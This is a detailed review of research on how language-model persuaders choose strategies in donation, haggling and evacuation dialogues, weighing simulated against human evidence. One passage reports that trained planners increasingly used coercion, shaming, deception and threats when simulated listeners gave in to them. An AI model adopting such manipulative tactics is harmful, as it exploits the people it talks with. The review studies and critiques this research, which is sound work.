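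A paired test would be better still, because the same 300 personas met every persuader. The English long list gained 28 successes overall. If 28 persuadees switched from refusing to agreeing and nobody switched back, z would be 28/√28, or 5.3. If 90 switched to agreeing and 62 to refusing, z would be 28/√152, or 2.3. Telling these cases apart requires each dialogue's outcome, which the published totals don't include.

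Each list had only one set of descriptions, so these tests can't show whether different wording would have changed the result. Running more conversations with the same descriptions wouldn't show this either.

### Were the borrowed definitions noise?

Nozue and colleagues suspect that the short list did worse with descriptions because they took the definitions from earlier work without adapting them to a persuader, which then treated them as noise. But if the persuader had ignored the definitions, its choices would have stayed much the same. Instead, about 29% of its turns in Japanese and 26% in English would need a different label to match the share of each strategy without definitions. The changes weren't random either, since a type of question with an obscure name became common in Japanese once the prompt explained it. The persuader seems to have used the definitions and then made choices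 that worked less well.

The rise in credibility appeals is one possible cause. With the short list, adding descriptions raised their share of turns from 6.3% to 18.9% in Japanese and from 12.0% to 20.5% in English. With the long list, their share rose by only about two percentage points in either language. But credibility appeals were among the strategies that most often came before a rise in willingness among reluctant persuadees, and those were the people lost with the short list, nine in each language. If these appeals were the cause, the most likely reason is that the persuader used them too often or at the wrong time.

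Research on how models sort texts into categories suggests that definitions may help most when the category names don't explain themselves. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared giving models the names of the categories with giving them a full codebook with definitions. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, where the categories depend partly on who attacked whom, the codebook raised the score of the small model Mistral-7B from 0.449 to 0.548 out of 1. For reports of American protests, whose categories have plain names such as "rally" and "march", the score barely changed, from 0.665 to 0.658. By analogy, a definition of "source-related inquiry" should help a persuader more than a definition of "emotional appeal".

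Mishra and colleagues also attached the definitions to the wrong names. Mistral-7B still put 55.8% of the protest reports in the original category and followed the new definition for only 10.8%. If persuaders behave similarly, a definition may change how often the model picks a strategy without much changing what it writes under that name. The result may not apply to GPT-4o, though, because it is a much larger model and choosing what to say next is a different task from classifying a text.

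Who wrote the definitions may matter too. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* that definitions written by models often led to better classifications than those written by experts. This fits the success of the long list's descriptions, which models helped to write. However, the advantage was greatest when a model tailored the definition to each text, and the persuader's descriptions stayed the same throughout.

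The short and long lists differ in form and authorship as well as content, so the effects of these differences are confounded. Separating them would take two more persuaders, one given the short list's definitions rewritten as instructions and the other given the long list's instructions rewritten as definitions. If rewriting the short list recovered its lost successes, the wording would have caused the loss.

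Instructions can also do harm. Across four legal scenarios in DailyPersuasion, the persuader that had the long list with descriptions never beat the persuader with no list or the one with the short list. Nozue and colleagues found its replies more general and abstract than those of the other persuaders, even when they had picked the same strategy. They suggest that the long list defines each strategy too narrowly or that the descriptions encourage abstraction. Four scenarios are too few to prove much, but a persuader could plausibly follow a strategy's description so closely that it neglects the person's situation.

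Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the gains with the long list. In a sample of the donation conversations, the prompt averaged 505 tokens per turn for the short list of strategy names and 1,273 for the long list with descriptions. The output, including the persuader's private analysis, was about the same length in both cases, averaging 157 and 153 tokens respectively.

### Harder listeners in English

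Descriptions helped the long list only in English. Nozue and colleagues suggest this is because English-speaking simulated persuadees are harder to convince, so a persuader needs better-explained strategies. The English-speaking persuadees were indeed less willing to give. When the persuader had only the names of the strategies on the short list, 14 of the 56 undecided persuadees agreed in English, compared with 45 in Japanese. In English, 53 of the 62 explicit non-donors ended where they had started, compared with 32 in Japanese.

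But descriptions reduced the short list's successes by 23 in English and 16 in Japanese. If a tougher audience made descriptions more valuable, they should have helped the short list in English, or at least hurt it less than in Japanese. Descriptions also made little difference with the toughest listeners in Japanese, the 62 explicit non-donors. They raised the long list's successes in that group only from 29 to 31, although there was plenty of room for improvement.

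It isn't certain that the listeners caused the lower English success rates, either, because changing the language altered the persuader's sentences, the persuadee's replies and the dialogue that GPT-4o mini rated. The persuader's English is the least likely cause. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a model acting as judge found English responses more persuasive overall than Japanese ones, which it rated as more formal and polite.

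Models also don't always give way more easily in Japanese. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measured how often three models abandoned a correct answer under pressure. On two sets of questions, Qwen did so 64% and 63% of the time in English but 10% and 25% in Japanese, while the GPT model held firm in every language. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) found that newer models agree with users less indiscriminately than older ones, but that the language still makes a difference. These studies can't settle whether GPT-4o's simulated donors give way more easily in Japanese, because giving up a correct answer is not the same as agreeing to donate in character.

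Translating the dialogues could help separate the listener's effect on the ratings from the rater's. If GPT-4o mini rated the English dialogues more favourably after they were translated into Japanese, at least part of the difference would come from the rater. If the ratings stayed the same, the persuader or the listener would be the likelier source.

### Conversations that stop at success

The simulated conversations end when the persuadee agrees, so resistant persuadees hear more turns and can hear more strategies. Suppose a persuader uses a new strategy every turn, and the persuadee's mood alone decides whether they agree. Someone who agrees on the second turn hears two strategies, and someone who never agrees hears ten. Comparing these conversations would suggest that variety puts people off, although it had no effect on either person.

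Nozue and colleagues avoid that mistake by comparing the success rates of whole persuaders. But failed conversations still weigh too heavily in their pooled entropies, because they supply a disproportionate share of the turns. When the short list gave strategies by name in Japanese, 24% of conversations failed, and these supplied 38% of the turns. In English, 49% failed and supplied 65%.

Conversation length affects the mix of strategies because persuaders do different things at different stages. In the human conversations that Wang and colleagues labelled, questions about the charity came mainly in the first three turns, credibility appeals were more common early on, and practical information about donating tended to come later. A persuader that often fails will therefore have more late-stage turns in its total. This may partly explain why every persuader had higher entropy in English than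 in Japanese.

The problem affects some comparisons more than others. In English, descriptions raised the short list's failures from 146 to 169, so longer conversations may account for some of its rise in entropy. Descriptions lowered the long list's failures from 147 to 119. If late turns add variety, the long list's unchanged entropy could hide a real increase in variety that accompanied its gain in success. The comparison between the two lists by name is safer because they failed almost equally often (146 and 147 times). In that comparison, about half a bit of extra entropy brought no extra success.

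A fairer measure would use the same number of opening turns from every conversation. The first turn gives the cleanest comparison because no conversation has ended by then, but it shows only how openings differ between conversations. Measuring variety within a conversation takes several turns, and by then some of the easiest persuadees have agreed and left.

### Varied appeals at the wrong moment

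In the failed dialogue about giving $1, the persuader varies its strategies without responding to what the persuadee says. It opens by asking whether the persuadee knows Save the Children, and the persuadee replies that they don't know much. When the persuader makes a foot-in-the-door request on the fourth turn, the persuadee answers that they are being careful with money and can't consider donating. The persuader later makes an emotional appeal, and the persuadee says that it sounds wonderful but that they still can't afford to donate.

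These three turns have three different labels, the most variety possible. The persuadee likes what the emotional appeal describes, but the appeal doesn't address the obstacle they named, lack of money. GPT-4o mini rated the persuadee as unwilling to donate after all three turns.

Nozue and colleagues note that foot in the door and emotional appeals often work elsewhere, and they attribute the failure to poor timing. They conclude that asking GPT-4o to reason before it picks a strategy isn't enough to make it pick a suitable one, and they propose giving that decision to a separate model. The long list already includes mutual concession, which seems to fit this case. Its description begins "Acknowledge the person's concerns and adapt the proposal." When the list included descriptions, the persuader used this strategy in about 0.1% of its Japanese turns, or roughly twice in 300 conversations.

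## What simulated listeners can and cannot show

Other researchers have already built the kind of separate model for choosing strategies that Nozue and colleagues propose. Most of these models, called planners, learn by practising on simulated persuadees. In simulation, the trained planners with the highest success rates use a narrow set of strategies. This narrowness may come from the simulation, because a planner learns whatever its practice listener responds to. So although the result seems to support the finding that variety doesn't persuade better by itself, it may be weak evidence about people.

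### How practice narrows the choice

In *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four published planners on three tasks: haggling over a price, comforting someone in distress and asking for a donation to Save the Children. Three language models took turns playing the roles. For comparison, the researchers also prompted the same models to pick strategies without training.

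Pooled Shannon entropy measured how varied the strategies were, without regard to context. A score called B measured favouritism by comparing the strategies a planner picked with those that suited the context. B is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. Each strategy i has a strength s_i and beats strategy j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). If a planner keeps picking a few favourites where other strategies would fit, their strengths rise far above the rest and B increases.

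The table shows results for the donation task with GPT-4.1. The last column adds success rates from Zhang and colleagues, who tested four of the same methods on 300 simulated listeners using the older GPT-3.5.

| Method | How it picks a strategy | B | Entropy (bits) | Earlier success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Picks directly | 1.02 | 2.08 | – |
| Proactive chain-of-thought | Reasons, then picks | 0.89 | 3.84 | 0.183 |
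| GDPZero | Simulates possible continuations | 1.20 | 1.91 | 0.247 |
| DPDP | Combines a trained planner with simulated continuations | 1.20 | 1.94 | – |
| PPDPP | Trained against one simulated listener | 2.92 | 0.26 | 0.323 |
| TRIP | Trained against many simulated listeners | 1.51 | 1.39 | 0.553 |

An entropy of 0.26 bits means that PPDPP used a single strategy in at least 95% of its turns. Proactive chain-of-thought, the scheme that Nozue and colleagues use, varied its strategies as much as if it had used 14 equally often, and it had the lowest success rate of the four. The two columns come from different models and set-ups, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the two planners trained by trial and error had the highest B on the donation task with all three language models, while the planners that simulate continuations had values much closer to the plain prompt's.

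To trace the favouritism, Huang and colleagues tested every combination of the three models as persuader, listener and judge, which gave 27 combinations per planner. They compared the mixes of strategies on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. In the haggling task, changing only the listener's model lowered similarity to between 0.2 and 0.4, while changing only the persuader or the judge left it between 0.6 and 0.8. In the emotional support task, changing the listener lowered it to between 0.1 and 0.3.

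This is good evidence that the listener matters most in those two tasks. The evidence is weaker for donations, where the paper gives no matching range for the listener and contradicts itself about the judge. It reports a similarity of 0.4 for donations and 0.8 for emotional support, which would make the choice of judge matter more for donations, but its explanation is that judges agree more about donations.

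A simulated listener's preferences aren't automatically a flaw, since people have preferences too. But the people a charity wants to reach are the same whichever model simulates them. If planners that practise against GPT-4.1 favour different strategies from planners that practise against LLaMA, at most one of those sets of strategies can be the best match for those people.

Huang and colleagues also added four manipulative strategies to the donation task: over-solicitation, coercion, shaming and deception. Over ten rounds of training, the planners they tested used such strategies increasingly, often with rising success. In one haggling dialogue, the simulated seller of a sofa and loveseat lowered the price from $550 to $420 in response to threats and disparaging remarks.

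The researchers conclude that tactics such as threats and shame make persuasion less effective in the real world, but they didn't test any people, and these tactics sometimes work on people too. Their experiment does show that a planner will adopt a harmful tactic if the simulated listener it practices on gives in to it.

### Variety of wording in a trained planner

In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) tried to build variety into a planner that chooses among 27 strategies. They trained it in conversations with a persuadee simulated by Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. After each exchange, another model estimates the persuadee's personality, and the planner uses the estimate to choose its next strategy.

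The system limits repetition with caps, such as three donation requests per conversation, and with rules that keep certain appeals from appearing together. These limits apply only while it generates training conversations. Once trained, the planner picks the strategy with the highest predicted value, no matter how often it has already used that strategy.

The system also balances relevance against diversity, but only when it chooses a sentence. After the planner has settled on a strategy, the system looks for a suitable line among those that people wrote in PersuasionForGood. It scores each candidate i as

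MMR(i) = 0.8 × sim(i, c) − 0.2 × max sim(i, j),

where c is the recent conversation, j runs over lines already selected, and sim measures similarity of meaning. Suppose one line has a relevance of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.90 to an earlier line, while another has a relevance of 0.75 and a similarity of only 0.30. The first scores 0.46 and the second 0.54, so the system uses the second. The persuadee hears fresher wording, but the strategy is the same.

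Zeng and colleagues compared six versions of the planner, using three reward formulas, each with and without the personality estimate. They collected 240 simulated dialogues per setting. The versions with the estimate generally earned more reward. Every version used the same caps and sentence scoring, so the experiment can't show what either contributed.

The outcome measure is also weak. The rewards are predictions that small models make from the dialogue, and these explain only 1.5% of the variation in actual agreement and 15.5% of the variation in donations. A planner could therefore score high on predicted agreement without persuading anyone.

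### Planners that infer beliefs and desires

Other planners aim to fit the strategy to the listener. Before the conversation, the planner in *MA2P* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) picks one of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven broad principles of influence, such as authority or social proof, and keeps it throughout. On later turns, it infers what the listener believes and wants, then turns the principle into five concrete strategies to suit.

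The researchers added these parts one at a time to a persuader based on GPT-4o mini and tested it on 525 scenarios of up to four turns.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain persuader | 0.45 |
| With inferred beliefs and desires | 0.57 |
| With concrete strategies planned from them | 0.66 |
| With one principle fixed for the conversation | 0.79 |

The last step is the closest these studies come to testing variety, and its result is evidence against variety. Holding the persuader to one principle raised the success rate by 13 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. But MA2P also chose that principle based on how well it had worked in similar scenarios, so the whole gain could come from choosing a better principle rather than from keeping to one. Testing a persuader that keeps to one randomly chosen principle would separate the two effects.

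The way MA2P keeps that record can itself narrow the choice, because it counts successes without dividing by attempts. If authority has worked in 25 of 50 conversations and reciprocity in 8 of 10, MA2P picks authority, although reciprocity has the higher success rate. The record also contains little evidence, because 500 practice conversations spread over 35 domains and seven principles leave about two for each combination.

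The more serious problem is that the simulated persuadee suits the planner almost by design. Its prompt instructs it to accept the advice if its belief and desire are satisfied, and MA2P tries to infer both. The judge is also lenient. It counts a persuadee who wants to learn more as persuaded, and it has up to four chances to make that judgment.

GPT-4o mini plays both the persuadee and the judge. It also gained the most of the five models tried as persuaders, 34 points compared with 20 to 29 for the others. That could mean a model is easily persuaded by text like its own, a concern that also applies to Nozue and colleagues, who used one model on both sides. But the gap to the next model is small enough to be chance.

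People had only a minor part in testing MA2P. Two students read a total of 400 pairs of dialogues and preferred the full system. An undergraduate who held ten blind conversations found the plain model more tiring because it was slower to address their concerns.

*Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner called TTBYS. From what the persuadee says, it classifies them as unwilling, hesitant or willing, infers the belief behind that attitude, and then picks one of nine strategies. When picking, it gives 30% of the weight to the language model's probabilities and 70% to the strategies used in the ten most similar moments of past conversations.

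With the small model Qwen3-8B, this method predicted the strategy in the annotated conversations 39.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GPT-5 without it. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the most common strategy, stating a view, makes up 29.7% of the labels, and always guessing it would score about 30%. Matching an earlier persuader's choices is also a poor test of persuasion, because those choices may have been bad.

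In a second test, six volunteers each chose five topics and talked with the competing systems, and five graduate students judged the conversations turn by turn. The judges preferred TTBYS to GPT-5 on persuasive impact in 42.8% of cases and GPT-5 in 26.3%. When GPT-5 reasoned before replying, the split narrowed to 42.5% and 36.3%. This test is better evidence than a simulation because the systems talked with real people, but the researchers didn't record how many volunteers changed their minds, or whether the better-fitting persuader used more strategies or fewer.

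### A penalty on repetition, tested on people

In an older study, *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) avoided simulated listeners, arguing that a convincing simulated persuadee was as hard to build as the persuader. They trained a language model on the PersuasionForGood conversations and had it write several candidate replies at each point. They gave the highest reward to human replies, a medium reward to candidates containing a persuasion strategy, and the lowest to candidates that repeated or contradicted earlier statements. A candidate counted as repetitive if at least half of all the distinct words in it and an earlier sentence appeared in both.

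The full system also had a filter that removed repetitive and inconsistent candidate replies, and a selector that chose among the rest. The selector was trained on about three hours of decisions by one human expert. Each version of the system talked with 50 online workers, who then entered a donation privately and rated the conversation out of 5.

| Version | Non-repetitive | Persuasive | Share donating | Average donation |
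|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.17 | 2.33 | 50% | $0.33 |
| Filter | 3.25 | 2.73 | 57% | $0.38 |
| Filter and selector | 3.78 | 2.72 | 72% | $0.62 |
| Filter, selector and penalty in training | 3.50 | 2.98 | 61% | $0.53 |

The selector, which learned which reply suited the moment, seems to have helped most. Adding the penalty in training brought no further gain in donations. With 50 people per version, the drop from 72% to 61% could easily be chance, so the penalty may have done no harm either. People rated the version trained with the penalty as somewhat more repetitive, even though its candidate replies contained slightly more persuasion strategies.

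These results concern repeated words, but a persuader can make the same emotional appeal ten times in different words. They are more useful as a warning about ratings, because the version that people rated most persuasive raised less money than the version without the penalty. The tests of MA2P and TTBYS with human judges rely entirely on this kind of opinion.

### Varied listeners and varied strategies

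"Diversity" in this literature often refers to the simulated listeners. Zhang and colleagues subtitled their 2024 study "Improving Strategy Planning for Non-collaborative Dialogues via Diversified User Simulation", where "diversified" refers to the 40 personas on which they trained TRIP.

There was good reason to vary the simulated listeners. PPDPP, which trains with only one, succeeded with 53% of simulated persuadees whose decision style was "behavioral" but only 12% of those with a neurotic personality. When TRIP trained with ten personas instead of the full set, its success rate was 0.473, only a little above its rate with a single listener. Removing its inference about the listener's thoughts and next moves lowered the full system's rate only from 0.553 to 0.513, which could be due to chance with 300 test conversations.

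Zhang and colleagues also found that planners trained with varied listeners improved more slowly than PPDPP for about the first 400 practice conversations and pulled ahead only after about 500. The test listeners were created in the same way as the practice listeners, with the same kinds of persona and the same set of ways to resist. The researchers also report that TRIP did better than PPDPP and a plain model with real users, which makes the result more credible.

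None of this implies that TRIP used many strategies. A planner trained with 40 kinds of listener might learn 40 approaches or just one that works tolerably on most of them. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, TRIP had lower entropy on the donation task than the plain prompt did with all three language models.

Huang and colleagues also compared each planner with and without personas for its listeners. B was higher with personas in all 36 combinations of planner, model and task. They report that the difference was not statistically significant, but it is hard to dismiss when it always goes in the same direction. At the least, personas did not remove the favouritism. They suggest that personas make listeners more predictable. A persona described as emotional may give in to emotional appeals almost every time, which a planner could easily exploit.

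Personas can increase the variety of strategies when the persuader has one as well as the listener. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Persuasion Simulations with Cultural and Speaker-Specific Information*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate topics such as immigration and the duty to have children. Without profiles, the debates were rather uniform. When both speakers were given a nationality and a personal background, and reminded of them at every turn, the average entropy over six strategies rose from 1.45 to 1.65 bits, and the number of strategies per round rose from 2.0 to 2.6.

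These speakers were not trained to win, which may be why the profiles broadened their arguments instead of giving them a weakness to exploit. Ma and colleagues wanted variety because real debates have it, but they did not test whether the more varied speakers changed more minds.

### The same persuaders in front of people

In a study of wildfire evacuation, the ranking of persuasion systems changed when people replaced the simulated residents. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that can switch persuasion styles at every turn, for example from empathetic to directive, to get a reluctant resident to leave. The study compared it with a plain language model and with one that could look up examples from past rescue dialogues. GPT-4o mini played the residents first, then people played the same roles.

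| Persuader | Success with simulated residents | Success with human role-players |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 81% | 74% |
| Model with past examples | 78% | 68% |
| DiPS, which can switch styles | 63% | 79% |

DiPS came out ahead with people, but after the simulation the researchers wondered whether switching styles in mid-conversation had made it incoherent and less persuasive. A reader with only the simulation results might well have concluded that variety makes a model less persuasive.

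The samples are too small to show which system is more persuasive. DiPS succeeded in 17 of 27 simulated conversations, compared with 22 for the plain model, and in 44 of 54 conversations with people, compared with 42. The role-players also weren't in danger and gave up nothing by agreeing to leave. The reversed order with people is a reason to distrust the simulated ranking, but it doesn't establish that switching works.

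The automated judge was a smaller problem than the simulated listener. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of the simulated conversations, with a kappa of 0.42. It undercounted successes by a similar amount for every persuader, 10 to 13 percentage points, so their ranking stayed the same.

Despite these problems, a simulation can present the same listener, with the same starting attitude, to two persuaders whose prompts differ by one sentence. It can also repeat this often enough to detect small differences. An experiment needs about 520 independent conversations per persuader to reliably detect a gap like the one Nozue and colleagues found, between 76% and 83%. The computing time for that many conversations is inexpensive, but a study with people would need to recruit more than a thousand participants.

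Results about the persuader itself depend least on how realistic the listener is. An imperfect listener is usually good enough to show that descriptions in the prompt change which strategies a model picks. Success rates depend more on the listener's realism because they reflect what the listener finds convincing. Before relying on a simulated ranking, researchers could at least repeat it with listeners and judges from other model families, as Huang and colleagues did for the mix of strategies.

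Agreement among several models still wouldn't be enough to show how people react, because the models learn from similar text and could share the same mistakes. The main arguments about variety concern reactions that a model playing a listener may not reproduce, such as irritation at a fourth emotional appeal or reluctance to part with real money. Only tests with people can show whether switching strategies strengthens or weakens those reactions.

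## Recorded conversations: which strategies go with a donation

In recorded conversations between people, the persuader's strategies barely help to predict whether the persuadee donates. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, labelled the strategies in every PersuasionForGood conversation and found that the types used explained only about 1.5% of the variation in who donated. Appeals to guilt were associated with fewer donations, and appeals to reciprocity with more. But persuaders adapt to how a conversation is going, so they may turn to guilt because the persuadee is already reluctant.

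Unlike the simulated persuadees, these were people deciding about their own money. Of the 1,017 persuadees, 545 (53.6%) donated.

### Labelling 10,600 turns

Only 300 of the conversations came with strategy labels, so Petrova and colleagues had three open models (Alibaba's Qwen3, Mistral Small and Microsoft's Phi-4) label all 10,600 persuader turns. Each model labeled a turn based on its text and up to five earlier turns, first choosing one of 11 categories and then a strategy within it. There were 41 strategies, plus nine labels for turns that aren't attempts to persuade, such as greetings. The main results use Qwen3's labels, and the other two models' labels serve as a check.

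Qwen found no persuasion strategy in 44% of the turns. The most common strategies were rational appeals (8.8% of turns), framing (7.1%) and credibility appeals (6.4%). Threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity together made up 0.2%, so these conversations can't show how well time pressure works on people, although Nozue and colleagues included it in their long list.

### How much the strategies explain

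Petrova and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a donation from features of the conversation. They measured its fit with McFadden's pseudo R², which is 0 if the features predict no better than the overall donation rate and 1 if they predict every outcome with certainty. The formula is

pseudo R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(overall rate),

where L is the probability that each version gives to the outcomes that actually occurred.

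| Features of the conversation | Pseudo R² |
|---|---|
| Nine strategy categories | 0.015 |
| The same categories, with the persuadee's sentiment and interest | 0.082 |
| Guilt, reciprocity, sentiment and interest only | 0.080 |

Even the 0.015 is partly chance, since nine features unrelated to donating would give about 0.006 on average in a sample of this size. The other two models' labels gave similarly low values (0.011 and 0.016). No single category was significantly related to donation after correction for multiple tests.

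However, the categories may hide some of the links between individual strategies and donations. Guilt shares a category with appeals to morals and values, and that category appears in 72% of the conversations. Applying the same formula to the published counts for guilt alone gives a pseudo R² of about 0.015, as much as all nine categories together. The figure is still low because guilt appears in only about a tenth of the conversations.

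Sentiment and interest explain more, but they aren't really predictors. Qwen rated how positive and how interested each persuadee turn was, and the researchers averaged these ratings over the whole conversation, so a persuadee who agrees by saying "I'd love to help" raises both averages. Even with this advantage, the pseudo R² is surprisingly low, reaching only 0.08, though many people in this corpus promised money and then gave nothing.

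Traits measured before the conversation are better evidence of what the persuadee brings to it, because the persuader can't have affected them. Wang and colleagues found that people who were more agreeable or put more weight on caring for others were more likely to donate.

### Guilt and reciprocity

Of the 104 conversations that Qwen labeled as using guilt, 32.7% ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the rest. Of the 72 it labeled as using reciprocity, 72.2% ended in a donation, compared with 52.2% of the rest. Both differences remained significant after a correction for testing 22 strategies. The gap for guilt was about 23 percentage points with each of the three models' labels, while the gap for reciprocity ranged from 6 to 20 points.

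Persuadees responded less warmly to guilt than to any other common strategy. In a typical example, the persuader says that children are dying of hunger and asks, "Don't you want to help stop that?" The sentiment of the persuadees' next message averaged 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.37 after persuasive turns in general. Petrova and colleagues suggest that reactance explains this. But they don't compare these replies with the same persuadees' previous messages, so the persuadees may already have been in a poor mood.

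Their example of reciprocity has the opposite problem. The persuader begins with "That's great! Every bit helps" and then offers a matching donation. The persuader would be unlikely to say this unless the persuadee had just said something encouraging.

### Does guilt cause refusal or follow it?

Petrova and colleagues divided the 104 conversations by where guilt first appeared, which gives some idea of how serious this problem is.

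| First use of guilt | Conversations | Share donating |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| Never | 913 | 56.0% |

The much lower donation rate after late appeals to guilt is what one would expect if persuaders turned to guilt when other approaches had failed, even if guilt had no effect. Suppose that 50 of 100 persuadees agree by the middle of the conversation and donate, and that 30% of the other 50 will donate whatever the persuader says. If the persuader tries guilt on 20 of those other 50, six of them (30%) donate. Of the 80 who never hear it, 59 (74%) donate. The donation rate is 44 points lower with guilt, although guilt changed no one's decision.

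This objection applies less to early guilt, because the persuader has had less time to notice resistance. The donation rate with early guilt was still 10 points below that of conversations without guilt, but with only 37 conversations the 95% interval runs from about −26 to +6 points, so early guilt could lower donations substantially or have no effect. The experiments that Peng and colleagues reviewed found that guilt appeals had a small positive effect on average, which is another reason not to take the 23-point gap as the effect of guilt.

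A similar pattern appears in arguments on Reddit's Change My View forum, where people post an opinion and publicly credit replies that change it. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) used a language model to label which of ten strategies each reply used. Conceding a point and showing empathy were associated with changed views, while attacking the poster's assumptions and changing the subject were associated with failure. Logical reasoning had a slight negative association with success. Here too, a reply may concede something because the poster has already started to change their mind. The study let each strategy's association with success vary with a model's forecast of success, but it didn't test combinations of strategies.

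### What noisy labels do

The three models assigned the same strategy to only 34.1% of turns, and kappa for pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Qwen found guilt in 104 conversations, Mistral in 35 and Phi-4 in 36, but all three found it in only 16.

An expert who reviewed 100 of Qwen's labels accepted 84. If every turn had one correct label and each model found it 84% of the time, all three would agree on at least 52% of turns. Lower agreement could mean that the other models are less accurate or that many turns fit several labels. The expert also saw Qwen's label before judging it, which makes it easier to accept.

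Random labelling errors usually make an association look weaker. Suppose 70% of the conversations marked as containing guilt actually contain it, as do 5% of the unmarked ones. If the errors are unrelated to donating, the measured gap in donation rates between the two groups is 0.70 − 0.05, or 65%, of the true gap. A true gap of 36 points would appear as about 23.

The errors may not be random, though, because the models read earlier turns before choosing a label. A model might label a plea for hungry children as an ordinary emotional appeal in a friendly conversation but as guilt after a refusal. That would put more failed conversations in the guilt group and exaggerate the gap.

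Of the persuadees in conversations where all three models found guilt, 37.5% donated, compared with 30.2% where only Qwen found it. The donation rate might be expected to be lowest where all three models agreed, since those cases are the most likely to be real. Petrova and colleagues take the result as a sign that the association isn't limited to blatant guilt. The comparison can't settle much, because one of the groups has only 16 conversations. Similar results from the three models also don't amount to three studies, because all three read the same conversations with the same outcomes.

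### The 2019 analysis

In their original analysis, Wang and colleagues compared ten strategies across 252 persuadees. Only donation information, which means explaining practical matters such as how the charity receives the money, was significantly associated with donating. They didn't correct for multiple tests, and ten independent tests carry a 40% chance of at least one false positive. They also noted that people who already intend to give are more likely to ask how to do it.

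The two analyses differ partly because they categorize the same sentences differently. The 2019 scheme counted guilt as an emotional appeal, so any negative effect it had could have been masked by the stories and appeals to empathy in the same category. That scheme also had no label for reciprocity. Wang and colleagues gave "I will match your donation" as an example of self-modeling, which showed no association with donating, whereas Petrova and colleagues use a nearly identical sentence to illustrate reciprocity. Practical information, the only strategy significantly associated with donating in 2019, probably counts as logistics in the newer scheme, which is not one of its 41 strategies.

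Donation size is a less reliable measure than whether people gave at all. Wang and colleagues report an average donation of $0.35 and a maximum equal to the payment for the task, while Petrova and colleagues report an average of $2.17. A few implausibly large entries could produce this gap, so the difference between the average of $0.67 for conversations that used guilt and $2.34 for the others deserves little weight.

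### When the decision shows

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* that much of a PersuasionForGood conversation takes place after the persuadee has decided. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They trained one on about 200 conversations written by GPT-4o, and the persuader succeeded in half of them. A small Llama model then read other conversations turn by turn while the probe estimated whether the persuader would succeed.

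In the human conversations, which average about 20 turns counting both speakers, the probe best separated successful from failed persuasion attempts at turns 8, 10 and 12, all taken by the persuadee. In DailyPersuasion's generated conversations, it separated them poorly until the last one or two turns. Simulated persuadees typically stayed sceptical and gave in at the end, while people often announced their decision midway and went on to practical details and goodbyes.

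The rules of the original task explain part of this difference. Wang and colleagues required each participant to take at least ten turns, so people who agreed early had to keep talking. Jaipersaud and colleagues also added failed conversations written with GPT-4.1 to the test set. The probe shows where the outcome is visible in the text, which may be after the person decides. In one failed conversation, its estimate of success fell when the persuadee refused and rose again at "Have a nice day!"

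The midpoint still matters for interpreting the strategy results, because Petrova and colleagues count strategies from the whole conversation, and anything the persuader says after the decision can't have caused it. If the persuader offers to match a donation after the persuadee has agreed to give, that offer still counts in favour of reciprocity.

A strategy can also be associated with a donation without having much influence on what the persuadee says next. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) measured how much better a language model predicts one speaker's words when it is given the other speaker's earlier messages. In 300 of the donation conversations, the persuader's messages improved prediction of the persuadee's words far more than the reverse (1.70 bits per token compared with 0.05). The gain from the persuader's messages was smaller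 where persuaders used personal stories, credibility appeals, foot in the door or donation information. Donation information was the only strategy with a significant positive association with donation in 2019, so this gain is a poor measure of a strategy's success. Goodall and colleagues also warn that a small gain doesn't mean a strategy is ineffective.

### The missing test of variety

Petrova and colleagues tested which strategies appeared in a conversation, but not whether the number of strategies or their spread predicts a donation. They recommend studying sequences and combinations of strategies next. Their labels are public, so other researchers could test whether variety predicts a donation without collecting new data.

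In the closest existing work, Labruna and colleagues also trained their network, with entropy among its inputs, to predict the amount donated. The network's typical error was $4.63, compared with over $100 when they asked language models for the amount directly. But $4.63 is more than the average donation, and they don't report how much entropy contributed to these predictions.

As with the simulated conversations, simply counting strategies would be misleading, because longer conversations leave room for more of them. Entropy has a similar problem, since four turns can't produce more than 2 bits. A better measure is the chance that two different turns, drawn at random from those that contain a strategy, contain different ones:

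D = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of turns with a strategy and nᵢ is the number that use strategy i. If a persuader uses four strategies once each, D is 1. If another uses the same four over six turns, one of them three times, D is 1 − 6/30, or 0.8. Both have used four strategies, but the second has repeated itself more.

The analysis would then predict donation from D while holding constant the number of turns, the presence of guilt and reciprocity, and the persuadee's traits before the conversation. It should count only turns before the persuadee first agrees or refuses, since later ones can't have affected that answer.

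Reverse causation would remain a problem even then. A reluctant persuadee may lead the persuader to try one approach after another, which would make variety look harmful. In their simulation, Nozue and colleagues could compare strategies among equally willing persuadees. The recorded conversations have no running measure of willingness, although the ratings of the persuadee's previous turn could partly substitute for one.

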